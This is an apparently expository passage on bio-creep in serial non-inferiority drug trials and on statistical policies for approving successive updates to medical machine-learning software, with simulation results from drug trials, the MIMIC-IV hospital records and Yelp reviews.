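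The choice of comparator made little difference. Everson-Stewart and Emerson compared two rules, one that picked the approved drug with the best estimated effect and one that picked the approved drug that gave an ineffective new drug the best chance of passing. In the worst setting with constant effects, 6.0% of chains approved an ineffective drug under either rule. A company trying to exploit the system would need to know which drug's effect earlier trials had overestimated, and it can't observe that directly. But neither rule always uses the latest approved drug as the comparator, so the result doesn't show that doing so is safe.

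Their measure also misses moderate declines. A comparator whose hazard ratio fell from 1.50 to 1.29 would have lost more than a third of its effect on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, but would not count as ineffective. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) defines bio-creep more broadly, to include approving therapies with a meaningfully smaller benefit.

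### Results from real trials

Reviews of real trials have mostly found no decline on average. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, looked for the results of registered trials run between 2000 and 2007, including unpublished ones. They obtained final results for 63 of 74 completed trials. To their surprise, the average estimate favoured the new treatments, and they concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

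Their later study sounds more alarming, but it measured something else. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and calculated how often a treatment that passed would really be worse than its comparator. This depends on how many of the treatments were worse to begin with, which the researchers had to assume:

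| Assumed share of all new treatments that are worse | Average share of passing treatments that are worse |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

Gladstone and Vach focused on the middle row, where most of the trials gave too little protection to keep the share below half. These are calculations of what the margins would allow, not observations of treatments getting worse. They acknowledge that the first row may be more realistic, because their earlier work and a review by Soonawala and colleagues of 170 trials from 1991 to 2008 both found average effects near zero.

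A more recent review, *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017), found similar results in 182 comparisons published in five leading medical journals between 2011 and 2016. The estimates favoured the new treatment in 95 comparisons and the old one in 87. The average difference in risk, where it could be calculated, was 0.04 percentage points. However, the review found a bias in how trials label their results. The new treatment was significantly worse in 22 comparisons, but under the usual reporting guidelines only four of those counted as inferior, while 15 counted as inconclusive and three as non-inferior.

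An average near zero is reassuring, because the treatments that pass should be somewhat better than the full set of candidates, but a particular kind of treatment can still do worse. In *Do non-inferiority trials of reduced intensity therapies show reduced effects?*, Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2018) looked separately at 36 comparisons between a therapy and a less intensive version of it. The estimates favoured the full version in 77.8% of these comparisons, and the old treatment in only 39.7% of the others. On average, the reduced version was 2.5 percentage points worse. The researchers regard this as suggestive evidence of bio-creep, although each comparison is a single step and not a chain. Software has similar changes, such as a smaller model that runs on cheaper hardware, so a developer who mainly simplifies a product may do worse than the overall average for drugs suggests.

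In the study closest to Fleming's example, *Secondary Analysis of a Systematic Review*, Komorowski, Bai and colleagues checked 32 antifungal trials for results that favoured the comparator over time and for series of trials with less and less effective comparators. They judged the risk of erosion to be uncommon, but they had few trials, and many were at risk of bias.

Medical devices may be a better guide to software than drugs are, because manufacturers release them in successive generations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of bio-creep when companies test new stents or valves only against the previous generation. Some of the trials tested treatments with no clear advantage to offset a loss of efficacy, yet their margins would have allowed a risk more than 50% higher. The review did not measure whether later devices were worse.

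### Tying the margin to placebo

Regulators have a remedy that doesn't require a placebo group in every trial. They can derive the margin from the comparator's proven effect over placebo, so that a drug with a small or uncertain effect gets a narrow margin. Fleming explains one such method, which the FDA introduced, using bivalirudin, a drug that prevents clots during procedures to open blocked heart arteries:

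1. Earlier trials showed that patients without the comparator had 1.82 times the odds of death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.40 to 2.32.
2. The method uses the cautious end of the interval, 1.40. A new drug whose odds might be 1.40 times the comparator's could be no better than placebo.
3. To preserve at least half of the benefit, the method halves it on the logarithmic scale. This gives a margin of √1.40, or about 1.18, which Fleming gives as 1.19.
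4. The trial estimated an odds ratio of 1.09 for bivalirudin against the comparator, with an upper limit of 1.32. That is below 1.40 but above the margin, so bivalirudin failed.

This kind of margin shrinks along a chain of trials as uncertainty builds up. Suppose the first drug's effect over placebo is 0.60 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.10. Suppose also that each later drug exactly ties with the one before it, in a trial with the same standard error.

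| Comparator | Estimated effect over placebo | Standard error | Cautious end of the interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second drug | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Third drug | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fourth drug | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The margin halves by the fourth drug even though no drug has done worse than another. It would shrink faster if the estimates also fell. A fixed margin of five percentage points would instead allow the same loss at every step.

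Requiring each new drug to preserve half of its comparator's effect still allows a large decline, because the new drug can become the next comparator. If each drug kept exactly half of the previous one's effect, the hazard ratio would fall from 1.50 to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05. Every drug would beat placebo, but the last would have very little benefit. To prevent this, the regulator could require each drug to preserve half of the first drug's effect. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo trials, not only on its later trial against another drug.

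The remedy also depends on old evidence. Suppose many bacteria have become resistant to an antibiotic that once worked well. In Fleming's version of this example, a new antibiotic that is equally useless against the resistant bacteria would match the old one, and anyone relying on the historical margin would wrongly conclude that both work. Using the cautious end of the interval leaves some room for error, but the interval reflects only chance variation in the old trials, not how much the drug has weakened since.

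Companies can also influence the estimate of an older drug's effect by choosing which trials to count. When one company tested the lung cancer drug pemetrexed against docetaxel, it estimated docetaxel's effect from only one of four comparisons, leaving out five sixths of the patients. There were arguments for this choice, such as the dose used, but Fleming notes that including the other patients would have made pemetrexed look much less effective.

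### How well the drug evidence applies to software

Software shares the conditions that make bio-creep possible, but the mild results from drug trials may be a poor guide to how often software will decline.

Drug chains are short. In the typical setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated, each chain adopted about three new comparators. In Fleming's antifungal example, it took more than 20 years to reach a third drug, while a company that releases a new software version every month could reach its third in two months. Small losses can therefore add up over far more versions in software.

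The expense of drug trials probably also screens out weak candidates. The bivalirudin trial had nearly 6,000 patients, and few companies would pay for a trial that size without good reason to expect success. This may partly explain why new treatments do about as well as old ones on average. Software candidates are much cheaper to produce and test, even with the cost of labelling cases, so developers may submit many more poor ones for approval.

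Drug companies know the results of earlier trials, as the pemetrexed case shows, but they can't adjust a molecule every month in response the way a software developer can adjust a model. The next version of a model also usually starts from the current one, so its quality depends on what the policy has already approved. Bio-creep was common in simulated chains that resemble this situation, in which each new drug was slightly worse than its comparator.

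Software versions are easier to compare accurately than drugs. Patients in a drug trial normally receive only one of the treatments, and some switch to the other. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch, the probability of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Two versions of a stroke detector can read the same scans, so there are no separate groups for patients to switch between.

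A developer can run the first version of a model on this month's patients, provided that its inputs are still available. Drug researchers usually have to assume that the first drug still works as well as it did in the original placebo trial. They can sometimes avoid a chain of successive comparisons by testing several options together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, for example, compares different lengths of treatment in one trial, which prevents the bio-creep that could result from shortening the treatment a little at a time. But each extra option needs its own patients, whereas a developer can test every software version on the same labelled scans.

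This advantage is smaller for software that recommends treatment, which Feng and colleagues leave out of their analysis. If two versions give different advice, doctors can follow only one, so a fair comparison may require a randomised trial, with costs and delays similar to those of a trial of two drugs.

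## Testing every update against all earlier approved models

A developer who can run old versions of a model on new patients' data can compare each proposed update with more than one of them. Feng and colleagues use these comparisons to fix the simple testing policies. Under their rule, hospitals get an update only if it passes a test against every model approved so far.

The rule rejects the last model in the chain (0.80, 0.80) → (0.775, 0.8125) → (0.7875, 0.7875), because it is worse than the first on both endpoints. It also rejects the proposal at (0.71, 0.66), which testing against the initial model would approve, because hospitals already have a better model at (0.80, 0.80).

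If the tests never made a mistake, no model approved under this rule could score more than ε below the best score any earlier approved model had reached on an endpoint. With a margin of five points, the largest possible loss would be five points however many updates followed, whereas testing against only the last approved model could allow a loss of almost 50 points on each endpoint in 20 replacements. An approved model would also have to beat each earlier one on at least one endpoint, so it could never be worse than the first model on both.

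The developer has to keep every approved version running and keep collecting the inputs each one needs. But the extra comparisons require no extra labels, since one neuroradiologist's reading of a scan can be used for all of them.

Feng and colleagues propose two policies of this kind. The count policy (aACP-BAC in the study) limits the expected number of bad approvals in a window. The benchmark policy (aACP-BABR) allows more bad approvals when the product is clearly improving.

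### Testing from the oldest reference to the newest

Each candidate is tested separately against every reference. Suppose there are ten references and the candidate is unacceptable compared with the fourth and the seventh. Either of those two tests could wrongly pass the candidate, which would normally call for a stricter significance level in each test.

Both policies avoid this with gate-keeping. They run the tests in a fixed order, from the oldest reference to the newest, and stop at the first failure. In the example, the candidate should pass the first three tests. The policy can make a mistake only if it wrongly passes the candidate on the fourth, because otherwise it stops before the seventh. With each test at a level of 0.05, the probability of any mistake in the family is therefore at most 0.05, even with a hundred references.

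The fixed order matters because candidates overlap. Suppose the developer proposes one version in January and another in February, and the policy approves the January version in March. If the February version's tests covered only the initial model, the policy would have no planned comparison with the new reference and could not approve the February version. The policy therefore also plans a test against every candidate still waiting. Nobody knows in advance which of these will become references, but with a fixed order, approval always requires getting past the first unacceptable one. As a result, a candidate may have to pass a test against an older candidate that hospitals never used.

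According to Feng and colleagues, starting with the oldest reference also gives a candidate its best chance of approval if the models are improving. But a good candidate still has more tests to pass. One with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests would pass all three only 73% of the time. The chance of approval usually falls by less than this, because the tests use the same patients and the oldest models are the easiest to beat.

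### The error budget

Gate-keeping controls the errors within one family, but the developer keeps proposing candidates, and each starts a new family. The count policy therefore has an error budget, α. Whenever it launches a family, it spends part of the budget on that family's test level. The levels of all the families in the current window must satisfy

Σ αₛ ≤ α

where αₛ is the level of the family launched at time s. When a family leaves the window, the policy recovers what it spent on it. This is a form of alpha-investing, a method that treats the permitted error as wealth to spend and earn.

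The simulations use a budget of 0.2 and a window width of 15. The window runs from T − 15 to T and includes both ends, so it covers 16 families if the developer proposes a candidate at every time point. An even split gives each family

0.2 / 16 = 0.0125

which is a quarter of the 0.05 that the simple testing policies use. For a single test, an estimated gain then has to be about 2.24 standard errors to count as significant, up from 1.64. To keep an 80% chance of approving the same good update, the developer would need about 54% more cases. A designer can also split the budget unevenly, for example by saving some of it for a major redesign.

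### Why the count stays within the budget

The proof has three steps:

1. A bad approval means that the new model is unacceptable next to some earlier approved model. The policy tested it against that model and passed it, so at least one test in the family was wrong.
2. Gate-keeping limits the probability of a wrong pass in a family to the family's level, αₛ. This holds whatever the developer has learned so far, because the tests use only cases collected after the proposal.
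3. The expected number of bad approvals is at most the sum of these probabilities. The policy keeps the sum of the levels in the window at or below 0.2, so the expected number is at most 0.2 as well.

The last step does not require independent tests, because expected values add up even when the events are related. Candidates can therefore be tested on overlapping sets of patients, and the developer can react to every decision.

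The published proof has a small gap because it counts only the families launched inside the window, and a family launched just before the window can still lead to an approval inside it. With a waiting time of five, 20 families could lead to an approval inside the window, and their full levels add up to 0.25. The formula for the budget instead counts families by when their waiting time ends, which also gives 16 families if all the waiting times are equal. Families near an edge have only some of their repeated tests inside the window, so the true limit should be close to 0.2.

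The resulting 20% limit on the chance of a bad approval applies to one window at a time, so the risk builds up over a longer period. At a level of 0.0125, the worst case is one expected bad approval for every 80 candidates. Feng notes that the guarantee also holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

### Earning budget through benchmarks

The count policy can be too strict if the goal is average improvement and occasional drops are acceptable. Feng and colleagues propose the benchmark policy for this case. It draws on methods for controlling the share of positive findings that are false, and on the idea of rewarding a company for real progress. They note that the FDA already does something similar, because each new clinical trial starts with a fresh error allowance.

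The first model is the first benchmark. An approved model becomes the next one if it passes a superiority test against the current benchmark, which is the acceptability test with a margin of zero. The policy then limits this ratio:

E[bad approvals in the window] / E[1 + new benchmarks in the window] ≤ α

A second ratio, with its own budget, limits bad benchmarks, which are models that the policy labels superior to the previous benchmark when they are not. The policy needs to compare a new benchmark only with the previous one, because if each benchmark is superior to the one before, it is also superior to all the earlier ones.

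With no new benchmarks, the denominator is 1 and the rule is as strict as the count policy. One new benchmark doubles the permitted total from 0.2 to 0.4. Three raise it to 0.8, and splitting that evenly over 16 families gives each 0.05, the same level as in the simple policies. The increase can be smaller because the policy also applies the limit to every shorter window. This stops it from using any of the total that it will lose when an old benchmark drops out of the window.

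The denominator counts benchmarks because a developer could easily inflate the number of approvals. If approvals earned budget, switching back and forth between two mutually acceptable models, such as (0.80, 0.80) and (0.775, 0.8125), would pay for more lenient tests without improving the product. Neither model is superior to the other, so switching produces no benchmarks. (Returning to exactly the same model would count as a bad approval, but the developer could get around this by moving the alert threshold slightly each time.)

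The benchmark policy gives a weaker assurance than the count policy. If a window contained nine new benchmarks, the ratio would allow two bad approvals in expectation, with no limit on how bad they are.

### Results in a stable population

Feng and colleagues ran both policies in the four simulations with a constant population. The benchmark policy had a budget of 0.2 for each ratio and allowed twice as long for a superiority test as for an acceptability test. Specificity comes before sensitivity.

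| Simulation | Policy | Models approved, including the first | Bad approvals in the worst window | Cumulative utility | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady deterioration | Count | 1.96 | 0 | 0.783 / 0.784 | 0.781 / 0.778 |
| | Benchmark | 1.94 | 0 | 0.784 / 0.784 | 0.782 / 0.777 |
| Rise, then decline and recovery | Count | 2.94 | 0 | 0.786 / 0.787 | 0.799 / 0.799 |
| | Benchmark | 2.92 | 0 | 0.786 / 0.787 | 0.799 / 0.799 |
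| Retraining on more data | Count | 3.24 | 0.02 | 0.858 / 0.825 | 0.954 / 0.952 |
| | Benchmark | 3.46 | 0.04 | 0.858 / 0.825 | 0.955 / 0.954 |
| Large improvements | Count | 3.98 | 0 | 0.753 / 0.753 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| | Benchmark | 4.02 | 0 | 0.757 / 0.757 | 0.802 / 0.802 |

Under steady deterioration, both policies usually approved one acceptable early update and then stopped. They ended about six points ahead of last-approved testing on each endpoint. Initial-model testing did almost as well here, but in the simulation with decline and recovery it made 6.3 bad approvals in its worst window, while the two new policies made none.

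The highest count in the table, 0.04, means two bad approvals across 50 runs, far below the budget of 0.2. The budget covers the worst case, in which every candidate falls just short of acceptable. Most candidates in these simulations were either acceptable or clearly unacceptable.

Last-approved testing shows the price of this protection, since it also uses a recent reference but has a looser test level. Compared with it, the count policy changed average performance by these amounts:

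| Simulation | Change in specificity | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steady deterioration | +2.0 points | +2.3 points |
| Rise, then decline and recovery | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |
| Retraining on more data | −2.1 points | −1.5 points |
| Large improvements | −1.7 points | −1.8 points |

In the last three simulations, last-approved testing made almost no bad approvals, so error control had few to prevent. Error control lowers average performance by up to about two points with a good developer, but it prevents a decline with a bad one. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies reduce bio-creep "without substantially hindering model improvements". That seems fair when progress is slow, but less so when it is fast, because the count policy lost 3.7 points relative to blind approval when improvements were large.

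That simulation was also the only one in which the benchmark policy had a visible advantage. Its utility was 0.757, compared with 0.753 for the count policy and 0.770 for last-approved testing. In the retraining simulation, the models improved so slowly that the benchmark policy often found at most one new benchmark in a window and could rarely gain extra budget.

The calculation that gave about 2.7 time points per four-point improvement for last-approved testing gives about 3.8 for the benchmark policy and 4.1 for the count policy. If the developer had kept improving at the same pace, ten time points would have brought about 15 points of improvement under last-approved testing, 11 under the benchmark policy and 10 under the count policy.

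The study's text reports a larger loss in performance. Both the preprint and the journal version say that the final models under the benchmark policy and last-approved testing differed by 4% on average, but the preprint's table gives 0.802 for both. The study also plots three settings of the benchmark policy, which spend the budget more or less greedily. The 4% may refer to one of those settings or to an earlier run.

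### An unlimited window

With an unlimited window, the budget would cover the product's whole life, and the policy would never recover what it had used. Researchers call the result alpha-death, because the policy eventually has almost nothing left for new tests. Keeping the level constant does not help, because at 0.0125 per family the levels add up to 1 after 80 families, and any probability is already at most 1.

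The usual solution is to give later updates smaller shares, as Sun and colleagues do for their AI analysts. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which proposes a way to certify successive versions of a deployed system, gives the kth test a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. The table applies that schedule to a budget of 0.2. The last column shows a good update's chance of passing, assuming that chance is 80% at a level of 0.0125 and the amount of data stays the same.

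| Update | Test level | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1 | 96% |
| 15th | 0.00083 | 48% |
| 60th | 0.000055 | 22% |
| 200th | 0.000005 | 9% |

To reduce waste, the method in the same paper responds to a refusal by first testing the next candidate on the data it already has, and collects more only if that candidate fails. After an approval, it passes the test level on to the next test. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (2025) proposes spending rules meant to avoid alpha-death in a series of experiments where the data for each arrive gradually. These rules can also abstain from a decision.

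Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. The budget would then have a known end date, and Balachandran points out that an equal split is enough when the number of updates is known. With monthly proposals for two years, each would get 0.2/24, or about 0.0083, and the good update in the table would have a 75% chance of passing in any month.

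Each time the experts renewed the budget, the new period would bring another 20% risk of a bad approval, so they would need to find and reverse any that had happened. They would also need to keep the old references. If each period started with only the model in use as a reference, the product could lose up to another five points on an endpoint every two years.

### The published comments

*Biometrics* printed two comments alongside the study, one by Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues (2021) at the FDA and one by Rose (2021). Both are titled *Discussion on "Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software"*. In their reply, *Rejoinder to Discussions* (2021), Feng and colleagues report that both comments raised challenges from real-world settings. They agree that "substantial extensions" of their work are needed to learn whether and how such policies can be deployed safely.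 They defend the narrower result that a seemingly harmless policy can allow bio-creep even when the data are representative and the population does not change.

In December 2020, possibly as a result of the exchange, Feng and the four FDA commenters began a joint project that the agency describes in *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*. One aim of the project was to approve updates by reusing a central set of test cases, because collecting a new set for every minor update may be impractical.

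### Reusing the same test cases

The count and benchmark policies need fresh labelled cases for every candidate. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) looked for a safe way to reuse one test set. Under their procedure, the developer learns only whether each candidate was approved, not its score.

This restriction makes the number of possible candidates finite. The second candidate can depend on one yes-or-no answer, the third on two, and so on, so there are at most 2ᵀ − 1 possible candidates across T attempts. For 15 attempts, that is 32,767. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among all of them, so a total of 0.1 would allow about 0.000003 for each test. An estimated gain would then have to be about 4.5 standard errors to pass.

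The 2022 study reduces this penalty in three ways:

- Alpha-recycling passes the level of an approved candidate on to later tests. In the simulations, the next test received 80% of it, the one after that 80% of what remained, and so on. This is safe because a correct approval has used up none of the permitted error, and once the policy has made a false approval, a second one does not change whether it has made any.
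- A second procedure also accounts for the similarity between successive candidates. Two nearly identical models tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same cases, so testing both adds little risk.
- A third asks the developer to specify a plan for future updates in advance. The closer the real candidates are to the planned ones, the less correction they need. Nobody deploys the planned models or sees their results.

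In one simulation, a developer tried to exploit the test set. The first model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. The test set had 100 cases, and the developer adjusted the weights of irrelevant measurements, continuing in the same direction after each approval. Testing every change at a significance level of 0.1 without correction led to at least one false approval in 75% of the 400 runs, even though the scores were hidden from the developer. By the end, the tests indicated that the area under the ROC curve had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the rate of false approvals at or below 10%.

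A second simulation had an honest developer who retrained a model on new data, with 800 test cases and 15 attempts:

| Procedure | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Alpha-recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling, allowing for similarity between candidates | 5 |
| Recycling, with a plan specified in advance | 5.5 |

The last procedure ended with an average area under the curve of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the Bonferroni correction. The ranking was the same on real intensive care records, where the models predicted episodes of low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. An update had to improve the area under the curve and keep the average predicted risk within five percentage points of the actual rate. The differences between the procedures were smaller on these records because the models improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

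In these experiments, each candidate had to beat the original model by a required gain that rose by 0.01 after each approval. This increase partly fixes the problem with testing against the initial model, but an update can still lose some earlier gains. If the original model scored 0.70 and the required gain had reached 0.03, a candidate at 0.74 could replace a model at 0.80. The procedures also work with other definitions of an acceptable update, so a designer could instead require each candidate to beat the last approved model.

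## What happens to each policy when the population changes

Every policy that tests updates compares models on past patients. Approving an update based on that test means assuming that the comparison would come out the same way on future patients.

Feng and colleagues distinguish three situations: the population is stable, the population changes but the models keep the same ranking, or the population and the ranking both change. The table illustrates them with invented sensitivities for a policy that tests a candidate model on winter patients and deploys it in summer.

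| Situation | Model in use, winter | Candidate, winter | Model in use, summer | Candidate, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable population | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Changing population, same ranking | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Changing ranking | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

In the second row, both models lose eight points, but the candidate stays ahead, so approving it is still right. In the third row, the candidate goes from three points ahead to six points behind. With a margin of five points, the approved model is now unacceptable, even though the winter test result was correct for winter patients.

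A changing population with a stable ranking calls for a different kind of test. The usual repeated tests pool cases from several months as if they came from one population, which can produce more false approvals than the test level allows. Feng and colleagues suggest testing each period separately and combining the results, for example with Fisher's method. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values (each the probability of a result at least as favourable to the candidate if the null hypothesis were true):

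X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose three months of data give p-values of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12. None is below 0.05, but X is 13.9, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.03. The method works here because the null hypothesis is either true in every month or false in every month.

When the ranking changes often, no such correction is available. An approval that looks bad one month may look very good the next, so it isn't clear what counts as a bad approval. In the journal version, Feng and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of every proposed model's performance and checking that the ranking stays reasonably stable before relying on their policies. This check can detect past changes in the ranking, but it can't rule out a first change next month.

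### A simulation with rising and falling performance

Feng and colleagues simulated all three situations with models whose sensitivity and specificity follow a sine wave over time. Each proposed model is worse on average than the model in use, so the best policy is to refuse every proposed model. In the second situation, the two models' waves rise and fall together, and the proposed model is always unacceptable. In the third, the waves are half a cycle apart, so the proposed model is at its best when the model in use is at its worst.

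The simulation lasts 100 time points, with 300 new cases at each. A candidate can wait at most five time points. The study reports results for fixed approval and the count policy, which tests each update against all earlier approved models. The benchmark policy did about as well as the count policy. Specificity comes before sensitivity.

| Situation | Policy | Models approved, including the first | Cumulative utility | Final performance |
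|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable population | Count | 1.02 | 0.712 / 0.712 | 0.712 / 0.712 |
| | Fixed | 1.00 | 0.712 / 0.712 | 0.712 / 0.712 |
| Same ranking | Count | 1.02 | 0.712 / 0.712 | 0.651 / 0.651 |
| | Fixed | 1.00 | 0.712 / 0.712 | 0.651 / 0.652 |
| Changing ranking | Count | 1.82 | 0.687 / 0.687 | 0.632 / 0.633 |
| | Fixed | 1.00 | 0.711 / 0.712 | 0.772 / 0.773 |

In the first two situations, the count policy made one bad approval across 50 runs. When the ranking changed, it averaged 0.82 replacements per run and ended 14 points behind fixed approval on both endpoints.

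Most of that final gap depends on when the simulation stopped. The first model averaged about 0.71 in all three situations, but it finished at 0.651 in one, where the simulation ended near a low point of the model's cycle, and at 0.772 in another, where it ended near a high point. If the third simulation had stopped half a cycle later, the first model would have been near its low point and its replacements near their high points. Cumulative utility depends much less on the stopping point, and by that measure the count policy lost about 2.5 points.

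Testing against more references did not prevent the loss, because all the comparisons used the same few time points. If a cycle is much longer than the five time points a candidate can wait, the test covers only part of it. More cases per time point would make the comparison more precise but still misleading. A designer who expects a yearly cycle could require a full year of data before each approval, but this would also delay good updates by a year.

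Feng and colleagues did not report the other three simple policies in this simulation. Blind approval would have done worse, because every proposal was worse on average than the model it replaced. Initial-model testing and last-approved testing would probably have approved more of the misleading candidates than the count policy, because they use a looser test level.

### When no version performs well

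Comparing models with one another can also miss a decline that affects all of them. Suppose the first model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65% as the patients change, and a candidate's sensitivity is 68% on the same patients. The candidate can pass a test against the first model, and it is the better choice if the hospital must use one of them. But doctors working without the software might catch 70% of cases, more than either model would. None of the four simple policies includes an option to withdraw the product, although *AEGIS* has a separate alarm for a model in use that may have become unsafe.

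Feng's 2020 study adds an option to abstain from making a prediction for a patient. The hospital could then refer the patient to a specialist or order more tests. The study measures performance by risk, the average penalty for prediction errors. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty, δ. If δ is 0.1, for example, a model with an average penalty of 0.15 performs worse than abstaining for every patient.

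A fixed cost is a simplification, because specialists who can see ten extra patients a day may not be able to see a hundred. But it gives the policy a standard that doesn't fall when every model gets worse.

Feng compared four fixed strategies:

- Always abstaining uses none of the developer's models.
- Blind approval works as before, except that Feng's approximation of it excludes versions that appear much worse than abstaining.
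- Repeated t-tests check whether each version is non-inferior to abstaining, then deploy the one with the best record. Unlike initial-model testing, this strategy does not compare versions with the first model.
- MarkovHedge, an algorithm designed for adversarial change, gives every version and the abstention option a weight. After each batch of data, it reduces the weights of options with high losses and moves some weight to newer versions. It always keeps some probability of abstaining.

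Feng's own method, learning-to-approve, runs several strategies at once and learns which to trust. Each strategy starts with the same weight. After every batch of monitoring data, the method multiplies the weight of strategy j by

exp(−λ × loss of strategy j)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The learning rate λ, which averaged 1.6 in the simulations, controls how quickly the weights change. If one strategy has a loss of 0.10 and another 0.30 in every period, the better one has 58% of the weight after one period and 96% after ten.

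The product deployed in hospitals therefore abstains with some probability and otherwise averages the predictions of several versions according to their weights. Feng compares this with clinical trials that assign more patients to a treatment as evidence for it builds up.

### Four simulated settings

The simulations last 50 time points, with 75 labelled cases at each, and Feng ran each setting 15 times. The developer retrains a logistic regression model at every time point. The penalty for abstaining equals the first model's risk.

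| Setting | What changes in the population | Data the developer trains on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts that follow approvals | A shift each time the t-test strategy approves a version | The last four time points | MarkovHedge did well and t-tests did poorly |
| Small, frequent shifts | Small random changes every four time points | Between one and five recent time points, in rotation | Learning-to-approve beat all four fixed strategies |
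| Stable, with improving models | Nothing | All the data so far | T-tests did well and MarkovHedge did poorly |
| Stable, with unreliable models | Nothing | Usually the last two time points, but all the data every fourth time | T-tests did well and MarkovHedge did poorly |

Feng tested two forms of learning-to-approve. One chose among the four fixed strategies, and the other chose among 12 configurations with different degrees of caution. Only the second matched or beat the best fixed strategy in every scenario. Its advantage came from the small, frequent shifts, where neither the fixed strategies nor any mixture of them fit well.

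The larger version also raised its abstention rate when shifts followed approvals, kept it steady under small shifts and lowered it in the stable populations. MarkovHedge made similar adjustments but learned much more slowly, so it kept abstaining when good models were available.

### Why shifts after approvals defeat the t-test

In the first setting, the population stays the same while the t-test strategy gathers evidence about a new version. Once the strategy approves it, the population changes and the version becomes worse than abstaining. The strategy needs more data to detect this, and when it approves a replacement, the population changes again. Each approval may be correct for the patients in the test, but hospitals repeatedly get a model that no longer suits their patients.

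MarkovHedge is less vulnerable because it always keeps some weight on abstaining and shifts weight away from a version as soon as that version's losses rise.

Approving a model can change the data, for example when doctors begin to trust or distrust its predictions, though Feng doesn't expect real populations to work against a policy deliberately. In their 2022 article on monitoring clinical AI, Feng and colleagues describe a warning system for episodes of low blood pressure. Staff may respond to an alert with fluids or drugs that prevent the episode, which makes the alert look like a false alarm. They point out that a more effective system will therefore appear to deteriorate faster.

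Suppose 80 of every 100 alerts would have been right without treatment, and treatment prevents 60 of those 80 episodes. Only 20 alerts now look right in the records. A candidate that gave no alert for the 60 patients whose episodes were prevented would appear more accurate than the model in use, so a test on these records could approve a replacement that misses the patients who most need treatment.

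A hospital could measure the true accuracy by withholding predictions for a random group of patients, but Feng and colleagues note that this raises ethical questions. It could instead correct for the effect of treatment statistically, but this requires strong assumptions that must hold throughout the monitoring period.

### Results on hospital records and restaurant reviews

Feng also tested the strategies on two datasets, each covering about ten years. The first, MIMIC-IV, contains records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients at one US medical centre between 2009 and 2019. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, using measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care. The simulated developer retrained them every three months on the previous two years of data, and the penalty for abstaining was 0.1.

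When the first model was kept unchanged, its risk rose from 0.08 to 0.10 and exceeded the penalty for abstaining at several points. Blind approval had the lowest average risk, 0.075. Repeated t-tests and both forms of learning-to-approve kept average risk around 0.08. MarkovHedge did poorly because it abstained too much.

Blind approval performed best because conditions changed slowly and two years of records were enough to train reliable updates. Feng still considers it too risky to use in practice. Learning-to-approve gradually shifted weight towards blind approval, so it gained some of the benefit while keeping the option to abstain.

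These results probably understate how much hospital data change. To protect privacy, the dataset's creators shifted its dates at random within a one-year window, which blurs sudden changes.

The second dataset contains Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018, with exact dates. The models predicted each review's rating, from one to five stars, using its text. Each month, the developer trained a new neural network on the previous month's reviews, and 2,000 other reviews served as monitoring data. Risk was the average error in stars, and abstaining counted as an error of one star.

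The average error of a model trained in January 2008 and left unchanged rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. This time repeated t-tests did best, and learning-to-approve came close. One possible reason is that each network learned from only 2,000 reviews, so the newest version was not reliably the best, and the t-test strategy could keep an older one with a better record.

### What learning-to-approve guarantees

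Feng proves that the expected average risk can be kept below δ + ε, where δ is the penalty for abstaining and ε is a margin chosen in advance. The guarantee holds for any developer, including one who reacts to earlier approvals, and for population shifts that depend on earlier decisions, if the shifts are not too large.

The proof relies on the fact that one strategy, always abstaining, has a known cost in every period. A standard result for this kind of reweighting limits the average risk to

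(λδ + (ln m)/T) / (1 − e^(−λ))

where m is the number of strategies and T is the number of time points. The term (ln m)/T is the price of learning which strategy to trust, and it shrinks over time. With ten strategies, 50 time points, an abstention cost of 0.15 and a learning rate of 0.70, the limit is 0.30, or twice the cost of abstaining.

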